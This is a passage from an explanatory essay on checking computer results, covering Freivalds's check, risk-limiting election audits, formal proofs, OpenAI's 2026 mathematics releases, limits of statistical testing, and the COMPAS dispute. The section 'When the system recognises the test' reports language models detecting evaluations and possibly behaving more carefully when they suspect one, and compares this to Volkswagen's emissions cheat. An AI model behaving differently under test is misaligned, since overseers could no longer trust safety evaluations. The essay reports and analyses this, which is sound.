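A = 1 2     B = 5 6     claimed C = 19 22     correct C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8                 43 51                 43 50

r = (1, 0):   A(Br) = (19, 43)    Cr = (19, 43)    agree
r = (0, 1):   A(Br) = (22, 50)    Cr = (22, 51)    differ
r = (1, 1):   A(Br) = (41, 93)    Cr = (41, 94)    differ
r = (0, 0):   A(Br) = (0, 0)      Cr = (0, 0)      agree
```

Two of the four possible vectors expose the mistake. In general, at least half of the possible vectors expose a wrong C. Let D be the difference between the correct product and C. If C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry d. Multiplying that row by r gives a sum that includes d if its coin came up one and omits d if the coin came up zero. For any given results of the other coins, the two possible sums differ by d, so at most one of them can be zero. A wrong C therefore passes one round with a probability of at most one half,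 and 20 independent rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576.

For n = 1,000, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, around a seventeenth of the billion. For n = 10,000, the saving is about 170-fold. The guarantee depends on exact arithmetic, because rounding can make correct results differ slightly. It also depends on coin flips that the program cannot predict, because someone who knew the vectors in advance could prepare a wrong C that passed.

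Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks, which they called program checking. McConnell and colleagues explain that it differs from certification because it mainly deals with ordinary programs, which return no certificate. The checker may run the same program again on other inputs. Suppose a program reports that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program to test whether the result matches the first graph. If the graphs are different, a correct program will report a match exactly when the checker picked the first graph. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which graph was picked, so the program's answer will fit the checker's choice only half the time.

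### Checking an election

Institutions can work this way too. After 2002 many American counties bought touch-screen machines that recorded votes only in their own memory, so if the software altered a vote, there was nothing to compare the total with. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) describes a machine that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but that held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election.

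Rivest and Wack proposed that a voting system should be software-independent, meaning that people can detect a wrong outcome caused by a bug or tampering even if nobody has noticed a fault in the software. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, suggests imagining an attacker who can secretly replace any of the software. If the attacker could change the winner without risk of detection, the system fails. A machine with no paper record fails, but a scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes, because people can count the paper. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". In the strong form of the requirement, officials must also be able to correct the outcome without rerunning the election, which is possible if the paper has legal force.

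Counting every paper ballot by hand would be slow, so statisticians led by Philip Stark developed the risk-limiting audit. Officials choose a risk limit, such as 5 per cent, which is the largest allowed chance that the audit stops before a full hand count if the reported winner did not win.

One method checks an election result by drawing ballots at random and keeping a running number. Suppose the machines report that a candidate won 60 to 40 per cent. The auditors start with the number 1 and multiply it by 1.2 for each ballot for the reported winner and by 0.8 for each ballot for the loser. If the number reaches 20, they stop and confirm the result. If the election was really a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average exactly 1, so the number has no tendency to grow and has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The chance is even smaller if the reported winner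 actually lost. If the report is right, the number tends to climb, and the auditors need about 150 ballots on average. If the number hasn't reached 20 after a long time, they count every ballot.

For a reported result of 51 to 49, the multipliers are 1.02 and 0.98, and the average sample grows to about 15,000 ballots. Auditors need far fewer if the scanner records how it read each ballot and they can match each record to its paper ballot. Suppose the reported lead is 2,000 votes out of 100,000 ballots. One misread ballot can inflate the lead by at most two votes, so if the reported winner did not win, at least 1,000 records, or 1 per cent, must be wrong. With that many errors, the chance that 299 randomly drawn ballots would all match their records is 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent.

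| Reported result | Auditors read only the paper | Auditors compare the paper with the scanner's record |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | About 150 ballots on average | 29 ballots, if all match |
| 51 to 49 | About 15,000 ballots on average | 299 ballots, if all match |

These figures assume two candidates, no spoiled ballots and a risk limit of 5 per cent. The sample size depends on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. With a vote split of 50.1 to 49.9 per cent, the first method would need around 1.5 million draws, so a town with 100,000 ballots should count them all.

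The federal voluntary guidelines for American voting systems have included software independence since February 2021. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the property is necessary but not sufficient, because a system can allow checks that no one carries out. It cites considerable evidence that voters rarely look at the printouts of ballot-marking machines and are unlikely to notice altered votes. A count of those printouts could then confirm the wrong winner. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem, but auditors still depend on officials to keep the boxes secure and the voter rolls accurate. Rivest and Wack note that a system can be software-independent for most voters but not for a blind voter who needs software to read her ballot back to her.

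### The proof that nobody could survey

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Its proof raised the question of whether people should accept a proof that is correct but far too long for anyone to take in. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced the proof in 1976, nearly a century after Kempe's flawed one. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed nearly two thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest one needing five colours. This took more than a thousand hours of computing, and no person could repeat it by hand.

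The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can look it over and check it themselves. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. He concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine, and that mathematicians who accepted it were changing what they meant by "proof". Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this doesn't make surveyability part of what a proof is.

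In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole argument, including the computation, in the proof assistant Coq. This removed most of the practical worry. As with the seL4 proof, a sceptic only has to read the statement and its definitions and trust a small general-purpose checker, not a special-purpose program from the 1970s. She still relies on a physical machine, as Tymoczko could point out, but checking a long proof on paper relies on a physical brain, which is probably more likely to make a mistake. The formal proof explains very little about why four colours are enough.

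### The mathematics that OpenAI published in 2026

Mathematicians now face this question with hundreds of results at once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they concern 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company had put to the model, and that 42 per cent of the manuscripts come with a complete proof in Lean, a proof assistant. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to release further formal proofs as it obtains them.

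A Lean proof greatly reduces what people have to read. One 199-page manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have real part 1/2. The manuscript claims the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's library, and that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. A mathematician who wants to know whether the result is true can concentrate on those nine lines.

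She does have to read them carefully, because a checker verifies a proof of the statement as written, even if its author meant something else. If someone formalised a claim about primes but accidentally counted 1 as prime, Lean could accept a proof of a different claim. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

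The manuscript and the Lean code can also differ. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down after a finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the written proof with the Lean version and finds that one lemma in the paper states a stronger estimate than the code establishes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the team behind this finding, still thinks the code reflects a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the theorem may well be true even though the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof.

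Expert readers have to check the 58 per cent of results without Lean proofs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI removed three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. Errors could spread because some manuscripts build on others. One, about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the release.

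Willing readers may also be hard to find. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described works only if mathematicians want to read a proof and explain it to each other.

Infobae quotes OpenAI's description of the October manuscripts as raw research data. The company had set itself a higher standard two months earlier. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI helped to formalise the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had complete Lean proofs.

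Later in October OpenAI claimed a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered it. Mehlhorn's argument does not cover this case. He would let a company hide the program because everyone could check its output, but here outsiders have neither the program nor the proof. The committee has said it wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, which is reasonable, but until then everyone else has to rely on what the committee and OpenAI say about it.

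Whether someone needs to understand a checked proof depends on what they want from it. Someone who only needs the theorem can use it safely if the formal statement is right. The number theorist Dongryul Kim describes a less safe case in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture spared him some technical difficulties in his own work, but nobody had yet verified it, and he did not know whether anyone understood it. In the same article, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says that mathematicians need to know both that a result holds and why.

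Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relays a New Scientist report from December that outside researchers studying one of OpenAI's proofs realised it also settled a harder problem about the complexity of circuits. Nobody had set the model that problem as its main aim. The proof assistant could confirm the argument, but people who understood the field had to notice what else followed from it.

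### Decisions that have no certificate

A certificate is possible when the input and some agreed definitions determine the right answer, as the guests' quarrels determine whether two tables are enough. A scan usually doesn't determine whether a patient has cancer. A diagnostic program can mark a suspicious area, and a doctor can confirm that it looks odd, but the mark doesn't prove the diagnosis. A biopsy might, but it is a new observation that the program couldn't have returned with its answer.

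Bail decisions are even harder to check, because the right answer depends on what a defendant would do if the court released her. If the court detains her, nobody finds out. Employers have a similar problem with applicants they reject, and they may also disagree about what makes someone the right choice. Even if they settled on a definition, such as the applicant who will stay longest, no extra output from the program could prove today who that will be.

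Sometimes part of a decision can have a certificate. The bank could send its applicant the ten-line rule and the sum behind her score, so she could check the score herself. Cryptographers can prove that a bank applied a secret rule, without revealing the rule. Freivalds's check, with suitable allowance for rounding, could confirm the multiplications in the bank's neural network for a large batch of applicants. In each case the applicant would learn that the bank had carried out its procedure correctly, but not whether that procedure was a good way to decide who gets a loan.

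Election audits have the same limit. Rivest points out that voting software could influence people by showing one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. Auditors who compared every paper ballot with the machine's record would find no discrepancy, because they define a correct outcome by the choices voters made.

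## Testing, track record and the claim that reliability is enough

A program that reads scans cannot prove that its diagnosis is correct, but a hospital can test it on a thousand old scans for which it already has biopsy results. If the program gets them all right, the hospital has some evidence that it is reliable, without having followed any of its steps. The hospital can calculate how strong that evidence is with simple arithmetic, but the calculation depends on assumptions that are often false.

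### What a clean record shows

Suppose the program fails on a fraction p of cases, and the hospital picks each test case independently from the kind of cases the program will meet in use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find how high the failure rate could plausibly be after a clean record, we can ask which p would have left only a 5 per cent chance of such a record:

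```
(1 - p)^n      =  0.05
n × ln(1 - p)  =  ln 0.05, which is about -3
p              =  about 3/n     (when p is small, ln(1 - p) is about -p)
```

A thousand tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. A program with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound rises to 0.46 per cent. The election auditors who needed 299 matching ballots to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent used the same rule.

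A failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean one failure every two or three weeks at a hospital that reads twenty scans a day, but 30,000 failures a day in a service that people use ten million times a day.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

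The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the clean tests alone cannot show that. One failure in the thousand tests would raise the bound to about 0.47 per cent.

### Failures too rare to test for

The rule also works for systems that run continuously, if hours are counted instead of tests. The most often quoted safety target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this target, engineers would have to test it for about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines.

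The target is reasonable given how much aircraft fly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of a thousand aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds risk.

Engineers have looked for ways to claim this level of reliability with much less testing. Working for NASA, Butler and Finelli examined the two main methods in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and rejected both.

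One option is to extrapolate from the effect of fixing bugs. Testers find a bug, fix it, measure how much less often the program now fails, and project the trend forward. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after testers had removed 23 bugs. However, the last of those bugs would appear so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

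Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Running the system nearly twelve times as long made the average gap between failures less than four times as long. Testing reveals the bugs that cause frequent failures early, so most of the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

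The other option is to have several teams write the same program independently and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose three versions each run once a second and fail once in a million runs, or about every twelve days. If the failures were independent, two of the three would fail together only about once in 93 million hours, so the majority output would almost always be right.

But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For the combined system to be reliable enough, shared failures would have to be too rare for testers to measure. Butler and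 Finelli describe a case in which a century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, even though the true failure rate was more than 300 times the rate implied by independence.

### What experience adds

An engineer may know more about a program than its test results show. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how a record without failures should change what she already believes. In a simple version of their calculation, her earlier knowledge counts as b hours of running without failure. After another t hours without failure, she should give even odds that the program will run for a further b + t hours before it first fails.

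If she starts with no knowledge, b is zero, and a thousand clean hours give her even odds of another thousand. Her chance of a billion clean hours is about one in a million. To reach even odds of a million clean hours after testing for a thousand, she would have to start with a b of 999,000. She would then need to justify nearly all of her confidence with something other than the test.

Her company's record with similar products is unlikely to provide that. If a development method has worked in all n projects so far, and she knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one in twelve chance of failure on the next project. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

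A long record of the same product in use is better evidence. American telephone switches, which ran complex software, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But such a record is evidence only about the version that was in use. After a repair, engineers can be confident they have not added a new fault only if the program runs for a long time without failing. The same is true of a learned system after retraining. The bank's new network may resemble the old one, but all 4,801 of its numbers have changed, so the bank cannot simply carry over the old count of clean decisions.

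Testing can still be useful. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could in principle be tested to aircraft standards in about sixteen months. Flight controls receive around ten inputs a second, so their testing can't be sped up in this way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit on what testing could show. They said the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford, and that computers had become much faster and cheaper. They suggested that once testers can run millions of cases, the main doubt becomes whether the test itself can be trusted.

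### When use differs from the test

The 3/n rule assumes that test cases and real cases come from the same source. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a client who wants to use an operating system in a safety-critical product and has logs of 100 million hours without a failure. That is far more than the formula requires. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that such logs will usually prove very little, because the client cannot show that his product will give the operating system the same inputs as the earlier products did.

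They insist that the two patterns of input must be identical, not just similar. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The developer's logs would probably leave the mode out, since it has nothing to do with ordinary operation. If a new customer's equipment produced that combination once in 10,000 inputs, the software would fail at least that often, however many failure-free hours the developer had recorded.

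Differences can also come from outside the software. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program had been designed to work without satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. They would not have learned this from a record of normal operation, because the signal had always been there.

Ladkin and Littlewood's standard, taken literally, would rule out nearly every statistical claim about software. A hospital's test results from last year can still apply to next year's patients, even if the patients differ, as long as the same process brings them to the scanner. But the hospital does need to consider what might change that process. If it buys a new scanner, or a screening campaign brings in healthier patients, its thousand old scans may no longer represent the cases the program is used on.

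Someone may also choose inputs to cause a failure. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small colourful sticker that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. Ordinary photographs would not contain this sticker, so a classifier could pass any number of tests on them and still fail every time someone used the sticker.

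### When the test is wrong

Testing a program requires correct answers to compare with its own. If 1 per cent of the hospital's biopsy records are wrong, even a perfect program will seem to fail on 1 per cent of scans, and testing it on more scans won't help. A program that learned from the same faulty records might repeat their mistakes and be marked correct.

SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard measure of how well AI models write software until early 2026, had this problem. Each task asks a model to change a software project's code to resolve a real bug report or feature request. Automated tests then check that the change does so and breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company created this version because tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific, or unrelated to the request, and could reject correct solutions.

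In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, its own improved version of the SWE-bench benchmark. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6 per cent of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so much of the remaining gap may have come from faulty tests rather than the models' mistakes.

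The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise a score without any improvement in skill. So the benchmark could understate a model's skill on one task and overstate it on another, and no one could tell from the total score which had happened.

A replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, was little better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in how people regard them, but anyone can check whether a disputed task's tests reject a working solution.

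### When the system recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position. The cars kept within the American limit for nitrogen oxides during tests but emitted up to 40 times as much on the road, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice to the company in September 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

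The 3/n rule assumes that a system fails in use as often as it fails in tests. Volkswagen had designed its software to break that assumption, so more laboratory tests would only have made the evidence look stronger.

Language models can recognise tests without being designed to. Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones for *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in about 13 per cent of the conversations in one automated safety test that it was probably being tested. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

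Recognising a test may not change how a model behaves, but if it makes the model more careful, a good result on a safety test shows only how the model behaves when it suspects a test. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the times models mention being tested may miss many cases. Testers can make tests more realistic or, as with the cars, collect evidence from real use. Some researchers also look for signs of recognition inside the model.

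### The case for relying on reliable systems

Computational reliabilism is the view that if a system has passed well-designed tests on realistic cases and continues to do well in use, people may be justified in believing its results even when nobody can trace how it reaches them. Durán and Formanek developed this view in response to Humphreys's argument that people can no longer follow what simulations do.

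Durán and Formanek started from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. One of Goldman's examples is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may just be luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

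Goldman does not require people to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require them to give reasons for believing it is, and to show that those reasons are sound. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts by placing people at random. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the simulation is otherwise. Each reason therefore needs further reasons to support it, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this ends.

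They name four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation, which includes comparing results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which scientists build several different models of the same thing and check whether the results agree. If they do, the result probably doesn't depend on a simplification in any one model. The third is a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, since methods that fail tend to disappear. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weaker than verification and validation because experts can be idiosyncratic.

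In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to learned systems and sorts the evidence for reliability into three types of indicator. The first concerns technical performance, such as accuracy, error handling and data quality. The second concerns whether the system makes scientific sense, for instance whether its categories match concepts that researchers in the field accept. The third concerns how scientists and others debate, replicate and eventually accept or reject its results.

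The first type of indicator would include the error rate of the bank's network on past loans, and the second would include whether "missed a payment in the first year" is a sensible stand-in for "bad borrower". The third might include an independent team's attempt to reproduce the bank's figures. Durán acknowledges that he leaves open how much weight each indicator deserves and what to do when they conflict.

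A process that is right most of the time counts as reliable, but Humphreys points out that a few errors may be too infrequent to matter statistically and still be very serious. A flight-control program that failed once in a million hours would almost always be right, yet its failure rate would be a thousand times the aircraft target. Computational reliabilists can require a much lower failure rate, but then they face the limits on testing that Butler and Finelli described.

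### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that patients should care more about whether a diagnostic system is accurate for a clearly defined task than about whether anyone can explain it. He compares such systems to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have given lithium for bipolar disorder for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked.

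He adds that medical explanations are often wrong. A well-known example is a group of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats were associated with sudden death, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives. But in a large trial in the late 1980s, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

London argues convincingly that people can have good grounds for relying on something they don't understand. But drug trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or an alternative, and they measure outcomes that matter to patients, such as pain or survival. Many tests of diagnostic software, by contrast, measure only how often it agrees with existing labels, so they don't show whether patients do better when doctors use it.

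Durán gives the example of BenevolentAI, a company whose software searches medical papers and databases. In 2020 researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Someone could defend the choice by tracing the links the software had found between the drug and the virus, or by citing the software's previous successes. Randomised trials later showed that baricitinib reduced deaths among hospital patients, and a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it can rely on those trials without settling how far to trust the software.

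A drug also stays chemically the same, while a company may change its software every month. The 3/n rule explains why even good trials can miss rare harms. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients will probably include no cases. Doctors gave aspirin to children for decades before studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness.

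### A face classifier with a very good score

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used about 1,850 photographs. Roughly 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it would pick out the "criminal" about 95 per cent of the time.

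Durán discusses the case because the network does well on the usual technical checks. Wu and Zhang considered differences in lighting, angle and clothing. They also retrained the network with the labels shuffled, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. This suggests that it had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs rather than just memorised them.

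But this doesn't show that the difference between the two sets of photographs had anything to do with crime. The photographs of people without convictions came from different sources than those of people with convictions, and the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West have argued that the network may mostly have learned to detect a slight smile. Even if the sources had matched perfectly, the labels would record whom the police and courts had pursued, not who had committed a crime.

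The score would also be misleading in practice. Around 40 per cent of the photographs showed people labelled criminal. Suppose the police used the network to scan 10,000 people in a street, 100 of them criminals, and it correctly sorted 95 per cent of each group. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 other people, so about five out of six people it flagged would be innocent.

Durán concludes that accuracy alone cannot justify believing the network. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, institutions and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang had no good reason to think that faces reveal it. On his account, the network does well on the first type of indicator but fails on the second.

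This verdict seems right, but it makes computational reliabilism less distinctive than it first appears. Judging a system reliable now requires knowledge of what it is supposed to detect, as well as good test results. Wu and Zhang's test measured agreement with labels that did not mean what they thought, and this mattered more than the lack of an explanation. Aspirin lacked one too, but its trials measured pain relief, which is what patients wanted from it.

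### Who forms the belief, and what is at stake

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept that people can sometimes rely on systems whose steps they cannot trace. They object that Durán and Formanek attribute reliability to the computer alone, even though a person holds the resulting belief.

One example is a rescue robot that German researchers are developing for emergencies such as a suspected dirty bomb. The robot's screen might show "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator could take this to mean that a door is certainly ahead, while someone who helped build the robot would know how often such figures are wrong. Both see the same output, but only the person who helped build the robot has a reliable way of forming beliefs from it.

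The robot also draws a map of radiation. The map is currently designed for radiation from solid objects, so it might not show contamination in another form, such as a gas. A police officer who doesn't know this could rely on the map and walk into danger, even if it accurately showed everything it was built to measure. To find out how reliable the officer and robot are together, testers would need to include officers in the trials. Three thousand error-free runs by the robot's own engineers would be little evidence of what an officer would conclude from the screen.

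Durán has largely conceded this point. In a 2025 paper that Schmidt and Blatt quote, he writes that the process includes the wider setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm. Schmidt and Blatt reply that he does not work out what follows from this. They acknowledge that the computer's own error rate still matters, since even a well-trained officer can do little with a map that is usually wrong.

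They also object that Durán and Formanek never say how often a reliable process must be right. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the answer depends on the stakes, and illustrate this with a standard example from philosophy. A man goes to make a deposit on a Friday, sees a long queue at his bank and decides to come back on Saturday, because he remembers that the bank opens then. We would probably say he knows it will be open if little depends on it, but if missing the deposit would be disastrous, we might say he doesn't know until he has checked.

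Philosophers disagree about that conclusion. A defender of computational reliabilism could reply that the man's evidence is the same in both cases, and that the stakes only affect whether he should act on it. On either view, the acceptable failure rate for a system depends on the stakes, and the 3/n rule then gives the minimum number of clean tests. A film recommendation service might reasonably accept one failure in twenty, which would take about 60 clean tests to support. If the police could accept no more than one false "all clear" in 10,000 from the robot, they would need about 30,000.

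Few police officers could assess such tests themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. They would require developers to tell the certifiers about the system's main parts and design choices, the problems the developers expect, and what they have done about those problems. Computational reliabilism therefore still needs some transparency. A certifier with only the robot and its test record might never think to test it with a gas, but would know to do so if told that the map was built for solid sources.

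### Whether someone can answer for the result

Koskinen's objection concerns trust between people. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, she distinguishes trust from reliance, which can be disappointed but not betrayed. A climber relies on a rope but trusts the partner holding it. In large scientific collaborations nobody can check everything, so researchers have to trust colleagues to be honest and careful, and those colleagues must be able to answer for their work.

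Scientists use many instruments that they don't understand. According to Koskinen, this has been acceptable because somebody understood each instrument and could take responsibility for it. She argues that there is no such person for a learned system that is too complex for anyone to follow. She agrees with Durán and Formanek's description of how scientists use these systems, but objects that the two treat trust and reliance as the same thing and say nothing about responsibility.

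She considers whether a scientist and her software might together count as a single agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Some philosophers who favour this idea require the scientist to monitor how the software works, which she can't do if it is opaque. Others drop that requirement, but then the scientist's colleagues would be trusting her to answer for something she can't check.

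One possible reply is that people can take responsibility without complete understanding. The companies that sold aspirin could answer for its purity, their claims about it and their reporting of side effects without knowing how it worked. The builders of a learned system can also answer for how they chose the test cases, whether they reported every failure, and whether they released the system for a use they had not tested. Under Durán's third type of indicator, other scientists also have a role in challenging the builders.

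This reply doesn't address all of Koskinen's worries. She points out that a system may contain value judgements that nobody made. For example, a tumour classifier might miss more early cancers but raise fewer false alarms, only because that reduced its total errors in training. Its builders can measure and change this trade-off, but only if someone thinks to count early cancers separately. Otherwise, the classifier could have an excellent overall record and still miss cancers in the patients who had most to gain from it.

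## Auditing the decisions a system makes about people

An auditor can check whether a system's errors fall mainly on one group without tracing its steps. In an outcome audit, she collects the system's decisions, finds out what later happened to the people concerned, and compares the results between groups. In a paired-case audit, she sends the system pairs of invented cases that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's name, and counts how often the two get different answers. A paired-case audit requires no records of real people, only the ability to submit cases and see the answers.

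### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known outcome audit is ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that Northpointe, the tool's developer, named education and employment among the factors in the score but declined to share its calculations. ProPublica therefore had to audit COMPAS without them.

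*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's journalists used a public records request to obtain two years of scores from Broward County, Florida. They kept only the defendants the county had assessed before trial, and matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, about 4 per cent contained errors. They counted defendants as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years, because, according to Northpointe's guide, the score predicts a new offence within that period. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated 5 and above as "higher risk".

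These are their counts for Black and white defendants with at least two years of records:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. Its errors therefore tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants.

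Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion that the scores were racially biased. The company had analysed the same data but calculated how many of the defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk went on to reoffend. The figures were 63 per cent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 per cent for white defendants (505 of 854). A judge could therefore draw much the same conclusion from a higher-risk rating whatever the defendant's race.

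Both sides calculated their percentages correctly from the same eight numbers. ProPublica asked how COMPAS had rated people who did not reoffend, while Northpointe asked how many of the people with a given rating did reoffend.

### An equation that connects the two measures

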